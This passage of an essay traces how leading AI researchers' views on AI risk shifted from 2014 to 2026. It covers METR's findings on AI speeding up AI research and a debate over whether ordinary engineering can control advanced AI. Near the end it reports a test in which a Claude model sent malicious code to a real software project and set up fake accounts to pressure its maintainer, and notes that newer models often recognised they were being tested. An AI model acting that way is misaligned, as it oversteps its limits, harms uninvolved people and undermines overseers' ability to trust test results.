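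A 10,000-fold gain in twenty years takes about 13.3 doublings, or one every 18 months. This is a demanding pace, since doubling every two years would give only about a 1,000-fold gain. Schmidhuber's later claims imply the same 18-month rate. He told The Hindu in 2017 that hardware would improve by a factor of a million in 30 years, and Jazzyear in 2024 that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, computing should have been about 220 times cheaper in December 2026 than at the time of his session, compared with about 60 times cheaper with a doubling every two years.

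Schmidhuber also wrote that large recurrent networks had about a billion connections in 2015 and would soon have a trillion at the same price. The brain has perhaps a thousand trillion, or 10,000 for each of its hundred billion neurons, and he thought matching this economically might take "another decade of hardware development or so".

This does not fit his own rule. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the millionfold increase from a billion connections to a thousand trillion takes 30 years. A decade allows only a hundredfold increase. If a network's cost grows in proportion to its connections, the money that paid for a billion in 2015 would pay for ten trillion in 2035, or one per cent of the brain's total. Someone who spent far more could reach the brain's total sooner. A machine might also manage with fewer connections because, as Schmidhuber noted, the brain's are much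 slower. It is unconfirmed how closely prices and network sizes have followed either forecast up to 2026.

Cheap hardware would not determine when superintelligence arrives. Schmidhuber expected huge networks that quickly learn one skill on top of another, but admitted that he had "no idea what is going to happen". He compared a person predicting the future of humankind to a neuron predicting what its brain will do.

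### Has he changed his view?

Schmidhuber has hardly changed his view of the distant future. He repeated the ant argument almost unchanged in a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG. In July 2026 he told Schlak that robots able to use human tools and machines could build more robots, and that this would lead to a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself.

He did tell The Hindu that machines would at first be "very interested in us", because they would want to understand life and their own origins, and would later turn their interest to one another. This came from his work on artificial curiosity, in which a program earns reward for finding simpler ways to describe what it observes. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Yudkowsky challenged him about an earlier version of the idea at a conference in 2009. Yudkowsky argued that a machine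 that wanted only simple explanations could build devices that turn a short "seed" into complicated data and then reveal the seed. These would supply far more explanations per second than human science and art, so the machine would not need humans. This is a good objection to a machine with that single goal, but by 2017 Schmidhuber was claiming only that machines would be interested in us temporarily. Such interest is weak protection anyway, since biologists are very interested in frogs and still dissect them.

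His attitude to people who warn about AI changed more. In 2015 he called Russell's concerns reasonable. In June 2023, according to the podcast notes for MLST's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said that some of those writing letters about the dangers were "just seeking attention". He thought nobody could stop AI but people could channel it, because commercial incentives favoured AI that was good for humans. He was much more worried about nuclear weapons. A year later he told Jazzyear that AI "does not pose new existential threats" at present, and that raising AIs like children, in a friendly and responsible way, would greatly improve the chances that they benefit society.

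People can channel AI for now without having lasting control over it. Customers can reward only the machines that work for them, and Schmidhuber predicted in his keynote an AI civilisation that would "set its own goals". He had also told The Hindu that the comparison with children breaks down because nobody can prove that they will always do the right thing, "especially if they are smarter than the parents".

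## How the answers were cited and where the positions part

Within days of LeCun's session, one of the readers who had copied out his two answers on risk complained that people were using the phrase "AI risk" for completely different things. One person might mean lost jobs or the end of privacy, while another might mean five people in a basement starting a self-improving program that turns the world into computing hardware. Knowing that an expert agrees general AI could be a risk therefore tells us very little about which risk the expert has in mind. The reader wanted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford to ask experts about the institutes' most disputed beliefs, such as an uncontrollable intelligence explosion, which LeCun seemed to reject. The reader also wondered whether the institutes preferred not to draw attention to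 such disagreements, but offered no evidence.

The complaint about yes-or-no answers was fair. LeCun and Schmidhuber would presumably both have agreed that the danger deserved serious thought, but LeCun considered it remote and manageable, while Schmidhuber thought superintelligence was close and lasting control of it impossible. A year later, writers nevertheless sorted researchers into worriers and sceptics, and put the two men on opposite sides.

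### What the selections left out

Alexander published his list on Slate Star Codex in May 2015 in reply to Ramez Naam, who had asked on the blog Marginal Revolution what actual AI researchers thought of the risk. Naam had quoted LeCun and Ng, among others, and Alexander accused him of cherry-picking. Alexander's own list included only eminent AI researchers who had made several strong statements in favour of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". The singularity is the point at which an intelligence explosion leaves humans behind.

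Because of the "and/or", the post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* included people who expected the singularity without fearing it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted that robots would surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said that such machines "will not be under our control" and wanted legal and political mechanisms to make this turn out well. The post's title makes both seem to share the same worry.

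Schmidhuber easily met the first half of the rule. But Alexander quoted only the Reddit answer in which Schmidhuber called Stuart Russell's concerns reasonable and described the Gödel machine. He left out the answer about ants and asteroids, which contained both Schmidhuber's reassurance and his bleakest guess, that nobody could control such machines for long. The omission makes Schmidhuber sound much more conventional than he was, like a researcher who shares Russell's worry and has part of a technical solution.

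FastML made the opposite choice. Its digest includes the answer about ants and asteroids, down to the closing "You see, I am an optimist", but leaves out the reply about Russell. Anyone who read only this version would have thought he was cheerful and had no plan for controlling the machines, and would not have known that he took Russell's concerns seriously. Both publications quoted him fairly but incompletely.

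FastML's digest of LeCun's session left out more, omitting both of his answers about risk. All it kept on the subject was his scorn for people who claim to have solved AGI, which fits the way journalists were quoting him, as a sceptic. His remark about taking existential risk very seriously would not have put him on Alexander's list, but it would have supported Alexander's main conclusion that the two camps hardly disagreed. Alexander wrote that the sceptics kept making two points: human-level AI is nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and demanding bans on AI research is idiotic. He accepted both points and thought the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

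### Who changed their minds

That agreement did not last. In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away. He thought it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He also half-jokingly suggested building a specialised AI solely to destroy a malevolent general one.

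Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, ignored the joke and answered the rest. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that he and Bostrom also expected the danger to be decades away and were not worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's argument that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program schedules a factory and its objective covers output and cost. The objective leaves out a third variable, river pollution, so if dumping waste saves even a penny, the program will dump as much as it can. This can happen without any bizarre mistake, because leaving one variable out of the objective is enough to cause it.

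By 2023 the researchers had split in public. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Bengio signed, and LeCun and Ng held a public conversation to oppose it. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass humans in every domain within the next few decades. But he said it was too early to discuss how to make them safe until somebody had a blueprint, and compared it to trying to design safe jet engines before anyone had invented the aeroplane. This was a harder line than he took on Reddit, where he said the danger was far enough away to leave time to think about it.

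Ng guessed that AGI might take 30 to 50 years, and thought a machine that escaped and outwitted billions of people was implausible for "decades or maybe centuries". That is close to his position in 2015. He had said then that he did not know how to work productively on AI turning evil, but he now favoured more research on AI safety, with public funding, and cited the progress companies had made in training chatbots to be less toxic. Reducing toxic speech is a much smaller problem, though, and he still called talk of AI overpowering humanity a form of hype. Whether he still held these estimates in 2026 is unconfirmed.

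Bengio also discussed the aeroplane argument, and rejected it, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote after GPT-4 came out. An imaginary sceptic in the FAQ asks whether anyone could have worked out airline safety rules before the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this", Bengio answered. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind because their abilities had grown unexpectedly fast, mostly through scale. He had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years and now expected it in 5 to 20. With over 100 million people using such systems, he thought the field was well past the Wright brothers' stage.

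He also argued that regulators do not need to know exactly what they are regulating. International rules on biological agents apply regardless of the pathogen, and governments can require licences, monitoring and tests of dangerous abilities without knowing how a future system will work. This argument does not depend on the new dates, so it would have answered Ng's comparison with Mars equally well in 2015.

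Hinton changed as much as Bengio did. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) contrasts the ebullient advocate of neural networks he met then with the sombre figure who left Google and now warns of possible catastrophe, even extinction. One of Hinton's reasons, for which Bengio cites him, is that machines can share what they learn much faster than people can. Many copies of a network can learn from different data at once and exchange trillions of parameters, the numbers that store what each has learned, while people have to pass on their knowledge through language, at a few bits per second.

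Both men therefore changed their minds about what neural networks could do, and how soon. The main reassurance in the 2014 answers was that advanced AI was far off, so researchers who relied on that had to think again once they expected it sooner.

LeCun did not think it had shrunk that much. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he again said human-level machines would certainly arrive eventually, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. He thought language models predict text without a proper model of how the world responds to actions, so they cannot plan well in unfamiliar situations. He expected AI to remain a scientist's tool for a long time, like a staff of diligent research assistants. He said that even if the assistants become cleverer than the scientists, "we will still be their boss".

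### A formula for the disagreement

Bengio proposed a poll that makes it easier to see where these people part. He asked experts for the probabilities of four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
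- *C*: if *A* is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- *D*: even then, existing defences will protect people.

The approximate risk is

$$P_A \times [1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)] \times (1-P_D)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, treating them as independent. With a 50% chance of *A*, 20% each for *B* and *C*, and 90% for *D*, the bracket comes to 36% and the whole product to 1.8%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how far each argument can reduce the risk. Ng's main claim lowers *A*, which reduces the risk in proportion. LeCun's claim that engineers can design safe objectives lowers *C*. Even if it brings *C* down to zero, the risk falls only to 1%, because somebody may still misuse a machine that does exactly what it is told. He needs defences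 and regulation to deal with misuse, and those belong under *D*.

The formula has no term for how fast the machines improve. The gradual arrival LeCun described would help a great deal, because people could strengthen *D* as the machines improved. If the machines improved quickly, people would have to rely on the defences they already had.

### Would there be time?

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

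Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, and estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

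A doubling overall implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Let *c* and *a* be the rates at which these two used to grow. If total growth doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

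$$\frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2+\frac{c}{a}$$

If computing power and algorithms contributed equally, this factor is 3. If computing power contributed half as much as algorithms, it is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easy improvements are made first, she put the present figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

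Her calculation supports both sides of the argument. It makes a doubling look far more dramatic than it sounds, and if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it also shows that much of the extra labour doesn't translate into better models. In the model she uses, researchers who worked a hundred times faster would improve algorithms only ten times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

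Unlike METR, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Both findings can be true, since the companies may use AI differently, and a laboratory can automate a lot of its programming without finishing the whole process sooner.

METR's finding deserves more weight because outsiders made it and tested the most obvious rival explanation. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, but they reviewed internal data on their performance. That data matters a lot because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,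 AI improving AI.) But readers have to take much of the finding on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could speed up other developers.

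None of this amounts to a hard takeoff. At twice the old pace, a ten-year lead becomes five years, which is a serious loss but still leaves time to work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. LeCun could also reply that progress on tasks with clear answers will not supply the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks are missing. That reply is weaker now than in 2014, because AI that speeds up research may help people find those breakthroughs.

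Repeating METR's measurement at several companies through 2027, using the same index and including unreleased models, would do much to settle the matter. If the pace rose from two to three or four times the old rate without extra computing power, the gains would be compounding. If it stayed at two or fell, that would support LeCun's view. Someone would also have to measure the pace of safety research, for instance by comparing how long it takes to find and fix a known kind of fault with the time between model generations. The same AI tools may speed up safety research too, and if they do so equally, much of the lost time would be recovered.

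### Would ordinary engineering be enough?

LeCun set out his case for control most fully in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. First, he thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build a superintelligence but not smart enough to give it good objectives. He argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that a machine would have no such motive unless somebody built it in. Engineers could make it submissive and bind it to rules that serve humanity. Second, he supported regulating products, though not research. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people made them safer as the harms appeared. He expected the same with AI, which people would try on a small scale, then stop and correct if it did real harm.

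Russell's argument about omitted variables shows that a machine can do damage without wishing to dominate. Bengio added that even a machine that understands what people want may not act accordingly. Legislators have spent centuries trying to write down what they want from companies, and companies still find loopholes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw a case of this in July 2026. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute found that nobody was harmed. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although it frequently described such attacks as harmful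 when asked about them separately. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had already reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems during several tests.

LeCun has a reasonable answer to part of this. The testers had left the model's internet access on and turned its cybersecurity safeguards off, so the incident resembles his car without brakes. They caught the failure while it was small, investigated it, and found that newer Claude models attacked less, which is roughly what he said would happen. He could add that Claude is a language model, while he expects future systems with a different design to be much easier to control.

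But the testers were specialists in exactly this kind of danger, and their precautions still failed to keep the model away from a stranger's project, so it is hard to be confident that every company will do better under commercial pressure. The model could recognise the harm, but that did not stop it, so understanding human values is evidently not the same as having an objective that respects them. The improvement in newer models is hard to interpret because they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or just better at recognising a test.

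Ng's fallback was that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, but this works only while the company controls every machine the model runs on. These incidents show that a model can reach systems outside the company more easily than he assumed, though nothing reported about them suggests that a model copied itself to one.

Tests that a model cannot tell from ordinary use would provide better evidence. LeCun's confidence in engineering would look justified if several generations of increasingly capable models misbehaved less and less in such tests, including in kinds of situation they were never trained on. It would not look justified if the misbehaviour persisted, or if each fix worked only for the fault that prompted it. To test his separate claim about new designs, someone would have to build such a system and check whether it is as capable as a language model and easier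 to control.

Even after a long run of good results, AI would still differ from cars, whose manufacturers could learn from crashes because a crash killed a few people and everyone else carried on. Correcting harms as they appear is a sensible policy for AI only if people can survive and reverse the first serious failure. Tests on weaker systems can provide evidence about this, but they cannot prove it for a machine much more capable than anything its builders have tested.
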